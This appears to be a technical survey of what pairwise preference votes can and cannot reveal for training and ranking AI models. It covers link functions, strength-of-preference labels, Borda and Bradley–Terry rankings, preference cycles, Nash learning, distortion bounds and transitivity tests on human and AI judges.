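In their simplest example there are three possible answers: a best, a middling and a worst. A steady policy always gives the middling answer, while a risky policy gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise. The judges never make a mistake, so the better answer always wins. Two sets of qualities fit these votes perfectly:

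| | Best | Middling | Worst | Average of the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | Steady |
| Second set | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Risky |

Comparing the two policies directly doesn't settle the matter, because the risky policy wins half the time under either set. The paper's Lemma 3 proves this for any link function that jumps straight from certain defeat to certain victory.

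Lemma 2 concerns judges who do err, but in a way that nobody knows. Suppose the best answer beats the middling one 70% of the time, the middling answer beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. A logistic link explains these shares if the best answer is 0.847 above the middling one and the worst is 1.386 below it. A straight-line link that bends at 0.3 explains them equally well, with the best answer 0.2 above and the worst 0.3 below. Now let the risky policy give the best answer 61% of the time and the worst answer 39% of the time. Its average is 0.024 below the steady policy's under the logistic link, and 0.005 above it under the bent line. (The printed proof has the 61% and the 39% the wrong way round.)

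In the example with the unknown link, the two links rank the policies differently only if the risky policy gives the best answer between 60.0% and 62.1% of the time. If judges never err, the uncertainty is much greater, because the votes put no limit on the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss.

Judges make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so the frequency of their mistakes measures the gap. Perfect judges would always choose the better answer, however small the gap, so their choices would not show its size. More careful judges give more reliable verdicts but can remove the evidence about strength of preference. This is why the Preference-to-Reward theorem requires a link function whose slope never falls to zero.

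We can infer the size of a quality gap from how often judges pick the worse answer only if the noise in their judgments has the same known form everywhere. If careful judges are half as noisy as ordinary judges, the better answer gets 88% of their votes at a gap of 1, the same share it gets from ordinary judges at a gap of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models in which the noise can vary between answers. Doubling every quality and every noise level leaves all the vote probabilities unchanged, so votes determine neither the level nor the scale of quality.

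Data from Arena suggest that the noise varies. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), votes between two versions of the same model are as one-sided as the Bradley–Terry model would predict if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. For example, the fitted scores give yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. This is probably because two versions of a model write similar answers, so fewer irrelevant differences distract the voter. The 37% figure falls to 19% if ties count as half wins, but either way, the same gap in scores does not always produce the same share of votes.

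### One medical error against two matters of style

When one model is better on some prompts and worse on others, a developer choosing between them faces a version of the choice between the risky and steady policies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. On the first prompt, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. On each of the other two, model B has slightly better style, which is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A's advantage is worth 100 and B's advantages total 0.4.

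Their theorem says that no algorithm that sees only which answer is better can always select the model the developer would prefer. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on the better answer to each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models.
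3. Both developers produce the same dataset, since a vote records only the better answer.
4. The algorithm returns the same model to both of them, and one of them gets the wrong model.

Each developer has a single consistent set of preferences, so disagreement between judges does not cause the failure. Such trade-offs also occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on votes. The overall error fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher error than they started with.

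#### Can vote frequencies show what matters?

Real votes are noisy, and their frequencies would reveal the strength of preferences in the example if the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model with the stated values. The two style improvements would each win about 55% of votes, and the medical correction would win practically all of them. A thousand unanimous votes for the correction would put the medical gap above 5.8 with 95% confidence. This bound is far below the true value of 100, but it easily outweighs the combined style gap of 0.4.

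Whitfill and Slocum answer that voters can be unanimous about trivial things. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling error to an otherwise identical one with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second preference matters far more. This is the best argument against inferring how strong a preference is from how often people choose it, because near-unanimous votes can show that an improvement is obvious without showing that it is important.

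They also note that most datasets contain only one vote on each pair, which cannot show how often people would prefer one response to the other. A reward model can reduce this problem by pooling votes on many similar pairs, but pooling still cannot separate how obvious a difference is from how important it is.

#### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer in a pair with the better one. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs, taken from Chatbot Arena and from a set of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers then divided each labeller's figures by their standard deviation, so that labellers who named larger amounts wouldn't dominate.

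One high payment, 6.34 on the resulting scale, was for replacing an answer that read only "#NAME?" with a proper explanation of data structures. A low one, 0.13, was for replacing an accurate explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal one that was also accurate. The labellers estimated anecdotally that naming a price took 6–10% longer than voting.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the votes alone, then used both to predict payments they had held back. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error, which shows that payments contain a consistent signal about strength of preference that votes lack. But the test favours that model, because it had already learned the units used for scoring.

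Another experiment in the same paper tests the theorem more directly. Labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. A method trained on votes favoured the preferred model in most cases (83.3% of 401), but one trained on payments did better (90.3%). In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 33.3% for votes and 91.7% for payments.

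The gains were smaller in ordinary training. The model trained on payments chose the better answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for the model trained on votes. Weighting the pairs in proportion to the payments raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on differences of style, as expected from a method that gives more weight to larger improvements.

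The prices were hypothetical, and people may name a higher price than they would really pay. Rescaling removes the exaggeration if it is by the same factor for every price, but if people exaggerate more for medical answers than for poems, the prices will distort the trade-offs they are meant to capture. Five labellers are too few to represent the public. A labeller who fails to notice a medical error will also offer nothing to correct it.

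Even perfectly accurate prices would not show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences between models stay the same if a constant is added to the quality of every answer to a prompt, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A payment of 6.34 therefore shows how much better the second answer is than the first, but not whether the second is good.

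### Unlimited votes and the wrong strategy

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) derives a worst case for how much quality can be lost when votes record which answer is preferred but not how strongly. In the paper's setup, a language model can already use several strategies for answering, and further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. The model cannot identify the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same strategy for whole groups of prompts.

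Here is a version of their introductory example with numbers filled in. The model must use one strategy for all three prompts:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total quality | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 of 6 |

Standard RLHF picks A because A has the highest Borda score, which is a strategy's average win rate against the others. C has the highest total quality but never gives the best answer to any prompt.

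Their main theorem applies to every learning method, even one with unlimited computing power and an error-free vote on every pair of answers. For any initial model with $m$ strategies, quality can be assigned so that the best achievable result is better than the learned one by a factor of order $\sqrt m$. With 100 strategies, this factor is about ten, up to a constant. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to this worst case.

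Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning is one such task. A model that checks and corrects itself may solve more hard problems, but its answers to easy ones are needlessly long. For 50 questions, they took one correct answer that backtracked and one that didn't, and asked the AI model Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human annotator would. It chose the direct answer in a clear majority of cases. Each choice may be reasonable, since both answers were correct, but training on these choices would discourage backtracking, which may help on harder problems. The experiment shows how this could happen, though it used a simulated annotator rather than people.

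Noisy votes don't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the loss can reach a factor of order $m$ when judges prefer an answer of quality $u_1$ to one of quality $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Under this rule, an answer of quality 0.9 beats one of quality 0.1 in 90% of votes, and an answer of quality 0.009 beats one of quality 0.001 equally often. The votes therefore reveal the ratio between the answers' qualities on a prompt, but not the size of the difference.

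Taking logarithms turns the ratio rule into a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are log quality, so the missing constant matters here too. Adding a constant to the log quality of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted votes, but it multiplies the answers' quality and so changes how much that prompt counts in the total. The same votes are also consistent with Bradley–Terry scores that measure quality itself. This is a more serious case of Lemma 2's unknown link because the best policy can depend on whether the scores measure quality or its logarithm.

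A result from voting theory shows that the loss can be limited to a constant factor if the learner can also ask for some absolute scores. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of $\log m$. Zhao and colleagues suggest that labellers could provide this information by flagging especially poor answers or by stating how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

### Preferences about the whole system

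So far, quality has meant the quality of a single answer. People also care about patterns across answers, such as whether a chatbot treats two political parties alike. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what votes on single cases reveal about such priorities.

Suppose a rule must give each of two equally valuable gifts to either Ann or Bob, and a judge wants each of them to receive one. The judge has no good answer to who should get the first gift without knowing who gets the second. If Ann gets the second gift, Bob should get the first, and vice versa, so the arguments for the two answers are equally strong.

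Flanigan and Si prove that when this cancellation happens on every question, the votes contain no information about the priority. Even with unlimited votes, a learner that knows the priority might exist cannot estimate its weight.

The resulting decisions can be very bad. Suppose the judge puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring family, and Ann is a relative. The learner can infer only the preference for family from the votes, so it gives Ann both gifts. On a scale from 0 to 1, this outcome is worth 0.10 to the judge, while one gift each is worth 0.95 and only giving Bob both gifts is worse than 0.10.

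Failing to recover a person's weights doesn't always lead to bad decisions, though. Flanigan and Si also simulated judges who care about five features of each option and have no priorities about the whole rule. When torn or indifferent, the judges still had to choose. They did so by flipping a coin, by following their most important decisive feature, or by favouring the option most similar to themselves. The learner mistook all these choices for ordinary noisy preferences:

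| How judges chose when undecided | Average regret | Regret in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The error in the estimated weights, averaged over 40 simulated judges, was between 14% and 24% of its maximum. A learner can make good decisions on average and still give a poor account of what a person values. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants good typical decisions, but it should not be to someone who publishes the weights as a statement of human values, or to someone who needs a guarantee for every decision.

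Letting judges say they are undecided helped considerably. In one simulated setting, a learner that used these answers cut the total error in the weights to 0.014 after 100 questions, compared with 0.16 for a learner restricted to forced choices. This assumes that people report indecision honestly instead of using it to avoid difficult questions. Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people decided who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them.

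### What supplies a level

To turn a relative result into an absolute one, an evaluator needs an anchor, meaning at least one reference point of known quality.

Comparisons can help establish a system's absolute quality if the baseline's quality is already known. Suppose experts find that an existing system handles 80% of a set of requests correctly, give or take 3 percentage points. If votes on the same requests put a new system 5 points higher, give or take 2, the new system handles between 80% and 90% correctly. This works only if the votes measure the same kind of quality as the experts and the evaluator knows how to convert a win share into a difference in percentage points. The fixed reference in the Preference-to-Reward interface can't be used as this kind of baseline because nobody has measured its quality.

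A "both are bad" vote gives some information about absolute quality, but voters' standards drift. Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on these pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A 2023 certificate stating that voters would reject fewer than 20% of answers would have been false by 2024, even though the models had not changed.

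The drift can also hide progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%).

Unchanged models offer a way to correct for this. For each model, Chen and colleagues used votes on the other models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction makes verdicts from different months comparable, but it doesn't show whether the original standard was high enough for any particular use.

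One threshold is not enough if judges are more divided about some answers than others. Fang and colleagues prove that, if opinions follow a bell curve, two thresholds, such as the boundaries between "bad", "normal" and "good", determine both the average quality of an answer and the spread of opinion about it.

For example, if the boundary for "normal" is 0 and the boundary for "good" is 1, an answer that 84% of judges rate at least "normal" and 50% rate "good" has an average quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 98% rate it at least "normal" and 50% still rate it "good", the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

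Labels such as "good" can show absolute quality only if the boundaries between them have a fixed meaning. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took labels from AI judges and other reward models, and set the boundaries by how an answer's score ranked within the training data. "Good" therefore meant better than most other answers, which is still a relative standard.

Graded scales also miss small differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. These ties included 3,662 pairs in which a reference measure ranked one answer above the other. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. An evaluator who needs to measure absolute quality and rank similar answers should therefore collect both grades and comparisons.

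A program can check some tasks directly by running tests on code, verifying a formal proof or marking an exam with an answer key. The share of tasks passed is an absolute score and needs no link function. It covers only the tasks and properties that the program checks, so code that passes every test may still be insecure. Zhao and colleagues point out that research reports and creative writing have no such checker.

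A leaderboard's fixed reference rating does not measure absolute quality. Setting one model's score to zero is a convention, like measuring height from the floor of a particular room. If every model on Arena's text board had been worse by the same amount, Gemini 4 Carbon would still have scored 1,527 points.

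## Preferences that run in cycles

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every output has a hidden score and that people tend to prefer the output with the higher score. Under that assumption, preferences can't run in a cycle. But suppose people prefer system A to system B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. No set of scores fits these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. An evaluator who wants to name the best system then has to define "best" some other way, and the usual definitions give different answers.

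### Where cycles come from

A single judge's preferences can form a cycle. For example, a judge might compare three answers to a medical question. The first is accurate but dull, the third is lively but careless, and the second is in between on both counts. A judge who overlooks small differences in accuracy prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each is livelier, but prefers the first to the third because that gap in accuracy is too large to overlook. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 by the psychologist Amos Tversky as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive in this way.

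Consistent judges can also produce a cycle once someone pools their votes, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though no single rater's preferences do.

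Some cycles arise by chance. If three systems are equally good and each pair gets one vote, two of the eight possible results are cycles. Chance cycles become rarer with more votes, but only slowly when the systems are close in quality. Suppose A's true win rate is 52% against B and 54% against C, and B's is 52% against C. With 101 votes on each pair, the majorities still form a cycle about 18% of the time. With 1,001 votes on each pair, that falls to about 1.5%.

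The size of the majorities can help show whether a cycle comes from inconsistent judges. Anyone who ranks three systems consistently can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If all judges are consistent, the three shares therefore add up to at most 200%, a limit that Condorcet's raters reach exactly. The shares in the opening example add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of those judges must have cyclic preferences themselves, unless different people or prompts supplied the votes on different pairs. A total below 200% doesn't rule out inconsistent judges.

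### Best on average or hardest to beat

In the opening example, A wins 60% against B and 20% against C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.40. B and C both score 0.55.

The von Neumann winner is a random mixture of systems that no single system beats more than half the time. To find it here, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the chances that the mixture uses each system. Against A, the mixture loses ground by using B, which trails A by 20 percentage points, and gains by using C, which leads A by 60. These cancel if $b=3c$. Against B, using A gains 20 points and using C loses 40, which cancel if $a=2c$. The chances must add up to one, which gives the last column of this table:

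| System | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Share of the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 0.55 | 1/2 |
| C | 80% | 30% | – | 0.55 | 1/6 |

A comes last on the Borda score but gets twice C's share of the mixture, because A is the only system that beats B. C ties for first on that score because it beats A by a large margin.

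A high Borda score certifies that a system does well against a random opponent from this field. It does not certify how the system does against any one opponent. Here, people prefer A to B, and B to C by more than two to one. The score also depends on which other systems are in the field, so adding a second copy of A would put C alone in the lead.

No challenger from the field wins more than half its comparisons with the von Neumann winner, but this mixture does worse against weak opponents than some single systems do. Against a system drawn at random from all three, the mixture wins exactly 50% of the time, while B or C would win 53%, counting a meeting with itself as half a win. The guarantee against challengers also holds only on average over the mixture's random choices. A person who happens to receive C's answer would still probably prefer B's. A buyer who must install a single system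 could reasonably choose B, since its worst defeat is the narrowest.

Voting theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. It always exists, and if one system beats every other, making it the Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that system alone. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that only this rule meets two consistency conditions. Two groups of voters that would each choose the same mixture must also choose it when combined, and copies of a system must share its probability without changing any other system's.

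### Learning a policy that no challenger beats

Finding a von Neumann winner among three systems takes a few lines of algebra, but a developer training a model has to find one among countless policies. Wang and colleagues turn this problem into a game between two players, each of whom picks a policy and scores a point when a judge prefers that policy's output to the other's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policy, and each player's policy is a von Neumann winner.

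When the judge's preference depends only on the final state of each attempt, ordinary learning algorithms can find the equilibrium:

1. Make two copies of the task and give each its own learning algorithm.
2. In each round, let both algorithms complete the task and ask a judge which result is better.
3. Give the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0.
4. Repeat, and average the policies used along the way.

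This resembles Sparring, Ailon and colleagues' method in which two bandit algorithms compete. Here, though, both learners must have low regret even if an adversary sets their rewards, because each learner's opponent keeps changing. A learner has low regret if no fixed policy would have done much better against the opponents it faced. If both learners have low regret, their averaged policies are close to an equilibrium.

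Suppose a learner's regret after $K$ rounds is at most $bK^{1-c}$, for constants $b$ and $c$. Theorem 12 of Wang and colleagues then gives an $\epsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner after

$$K=\left(\frac{4b}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/c}$$

rounds. No challenger beats such a policy more than $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$ of the time. With regret that grows like $\sqrt K$, halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many rounds. Every round also needs a vote, so the method loses the economy of the Preference-to-Reward interface, which asks people only when the answer is in doubt. For preferences about a whole sequence of actions, Wang and colleagues adapt a different algorithm and need further conditions.

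The regret in this theorem counts lost comparisons rather than lost quality, and the two can differ greatly. In an earlier example, a system wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival, although its answers are worth 0.36 on average and the rival's 0.5. If these are the only two choices and one must serve all prompts, the first system is the von Neumann winner. Yet choosing it adds 0.14 to the regret in quality every round, or 1,400 over 10,000 rounds. The rival has no regret in quality but loses most of its comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that winning comparisons and maximizing quality are the same goal if votes follow a hidden score and the learner fully controls the outcome of its actions.

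#### Nash learning for language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the game to language models. The method first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because this model does not score responses individually, it can represent cycles.

Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, generates one response from the current policy and one from an opponent that blends the current policy with the original model. The reward is the preference model's output when it compares the two responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For policies small enough to write out as a table, they prove that the latest version of the policy converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game. Convergence of the latest version is useful because averaging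 many old copies of a language model would take a great deal of memory. They tested the algorithm on summarisation, using the AI model PaLM 2 rather than people as the final judge.

They also give an example of why a mixture may suit a divided public. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the groups are equal in size, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each with two-thirds of the votes, and the Nash policy uses each answer a third of the time.

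If the first group shrinks to 31.3% of the public, with 34.3% in each of the others, a policy that only maximises a fitted reward always gives answer 1. If the first group instead grows to 35.3%, that policy always gives answer 2. The Nash policy's shares move by only about two percentage points in either case. Standard training would switch less abruptly because it also penalises distance from the original model. The Nash policy is fair only in the sense that a lottery is, since people in the first group still get answer 1 about a third of the time.

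Several later training methods follow the same template, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

### Why a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda score

Most leaderboards and standard reward models fit a Bradley–Terry model, whether or not the votes contain cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted model ranks options by their Borda score if all pairs appear equally often.

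The reason lies in how the fit works. It adjusts the scores $\xi$ until each system's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a} P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\xi_a-\xi_b).$$

The left side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents. The right side increases with the system's own score $\xi_a$. A system with more wins therefore gets a higher $\xi_a$, no matter which systems it beat.

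In the opening example, the fit gives B and C equal scores, 0.405 above A's, or 70 points on Arena's scale. It predicts that A beats B 40% of the time, B beats C 50% and C beats A 60%. The true figures are 60%, 70% and 80%, so every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. More votes would only make the evaluator more certain of these scores.

Disagreement can distort the fit even without a cycle. Suppose three people value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while two others value B at 0.5, C at 0.25 and A at 0. On average, A is worth 0.60, B 0.26 and C 0.10, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair. But B has a higher Borda score than A, 0.7 to 0.6, because all five prefer B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that such cases exist.

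They also describe a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' votes. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If seeing the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%, showing it raises average utility by 0.12. But four out of five users vote against showing it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

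However, the Borda order matches the order by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution has no odd gaps. These conditions may hold when the deviations come from carelessness, but not when they come from a minority with a strong need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on a public dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a model trained on all the votes scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness votes. But the second model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions, so discarding the helpfulness votes did not solve the problem.

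### How far average welfare can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much a divided public can lose. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ means votes follow utility more reliably. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means that, in this worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

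If each person votes only once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Nash learning achieves exactly this guarantee. For the Borda score, the proven upper limit is the square of the same expression:

| $\beta$ | Chance that a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
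|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case may be better than its upper limit, but for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, which is twice Nash learning's worst case.

Some loss is unavoidable even in a population whose preferences contain no cycle. For example, let $\beta=5$, and suppose one special option is worth 1 to 19.9% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other option is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80.1% and nothing to the minority. The minority almost always votes for the special option, while the majority favors the others only weakly, so every pair splits 50–50. The special option is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the votes don't show which one is special. A method that guesses among many options will nearly always pick one worth 0.08.

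The upper bound for Nash learning follows from its guarantee that no other policy wins against it more than half the time. This includes the policy with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve bends only a limited amount between 0 and 1, that policy's utility advantage is also limited. With $\beta=5$, the Nash policy achieves at least 39.5% of the highest average utility. This is a guarantee about welfare, but it still allows regret to grow in every round. It also doesn't cover the opening example, because people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model can't produce shares that add up to 210%.

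Standard RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the policy close to the original model. Its reward model fits the most common comparisons best and may rank a rare pair in the wrong order. If the original model almost never produces the commonly compared answer, the choice is effectively between the two answers in the rare pair. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, and without limit for some ways of choosing pairs. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases.

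They also apply their Borda results to Chatbot Arena, and worry that it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues' weighting of the votes should correct for this, but it doesn't remove the loss that comes from ranking by Borda.

These are worst cases, and the losses in one dataset of real tastes were much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. When half the public wants one answer and half wants another, a single lottery satisfies people only half the time, but a system that can identify who is asking can give everyone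 the answer they want.

### What a test for cycles needs

Researchers test several versions of transitivity, and failing one of them doesn't always mean that there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time:

| Condition | What it requires of A against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 77.8% |

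If A actually beats C 65% of the time, the votes violate the last two conditions but contain no cycle. A clear order exists, although a Bradley–Terry model gets the margins wrong.

Most tests start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass because it contains too little evidence to reject the assumption. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that starts by assuming weak transitivity fails, and concludes that it holds only if the votes make failure implausible. The test requires the same number of independent votes on every pair.

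Certifying an order this way takes many votes when systems are close. Suppose there are three systems and the better one gets exactly 60% of the votes in every pair. Toyoda's formula then needs about 105 votes per pair to establish weak transitivity at the 5% level. For 55% it needs about 420, and for 52% about 2,640. If these percentages were the true win rates rather than the observed ones, a test with that many votes would still fail by chance roughly half the time. Collecting 2,640 votes for every possible pair on Arena's text board would take 240 million votes, about 26 times as many as it has. Toyoda leaves pairs with unequal numbers of votes or none, which are common on Arena, to future work.

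To find out where a cycle comes from, researchers need the same judges to compare all three pairs, using the same answers, and to repeat some of their votes. Otherwise, even with a large number of votes, they can't tell whether individual judges are inconsistent or the judges disagree with one another. Researchers should also randomize the left–right order of the answers and calculate how many cycles chance alone would produce. If they search thousands of triples and report the most striking one, the calculation has to account for that search.

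### Evidence from human votes

Existing data from human judges meet few of these requirements. The most informative test comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which analyses 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, a share that no set of scores can represent. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. The excess in the real data had a p-value of 0.008 and was largest for coding prompts.

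The departure is real but small. After correcting for noise, the Bradley–Terry fit loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the opening example, the loss would be 0.12 bits, more than 90 times as much. For evenly matched models, 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. The test can't identify the cause, because the votes mix different people and prompts. It also doesn't show that any three models form a majority cycle, because it tests the strictest condition in the table, which can fail without a cycle.

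*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists a violation of weak transitivity in early Arena votes, among the models RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy. A cycle found by searching through small samples may be due to chance. This cycle also did not affect which model came first, because one of the selected models beat all the others.

When professional designers judged AI-generated graphics for *TASTE* (2026), their majority preferences formed cycles no more often than random rankings would. The researchers checked 80 cases for cycles on each of nine criteria. Random rankings would produce cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below this level on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four. That fits a weak shared taste better than a split into opposing camps. But on the other five criteria the rate didn't differ significantly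 from chance, so these results don't prove that the designers share a taste.

### Evidence from AI judges

AI judges are easier to test because they will answer the same question many times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. In each task, every model judged all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

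The researchers tested strong transitivity. They fitted a flexible curve that predicts win rates from differences in Borda score, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and compared the violations in those datasets with the violations in the models' real choices. The models had significantly more violations than the simulations, even with the wording and order held fixed. The excess varied widely, averaging 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. The test uses the Borda score as a stand-in for the hidden score, and this approximation is accurate only if the hidden scores aren't too spread out.

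Violations in comparisons of city populations can't reflect a conflict of values, because the cities have a true order. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to confusion about particular items. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. One such mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices placed Denver third in two rankings and 41st in the main one.

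The same mixture model, fitted to human votes on the runaway car, identified three groups of preferences that an average ranking would hide. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another 26% favored protecting doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate consistency within one set of judgments from stability when the judge repeats the whole exercise. They measure the first with a coefficient from the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith:

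$$\zeta=1-\frac{\text{number of cyclic triples}}{\text{largest possible number}}.$$

With many items, $\zeta$ is roughly one minus four times the share of triples that form a cycle. A judge who flips coins gets about 0, and a judge with cycles in 5% of triples gets about 0.8. But a judge who invents a new random ranking for each run gets a perfect 1. Pokharel and colleagues tested three AI models on ranking homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

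Cycles can also make a ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, recount a study by Yi Xu and colleagues that found this in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare every system with one fixed reference. The opening example shows how bad it can get:

| Baseline | Resulting order |
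|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

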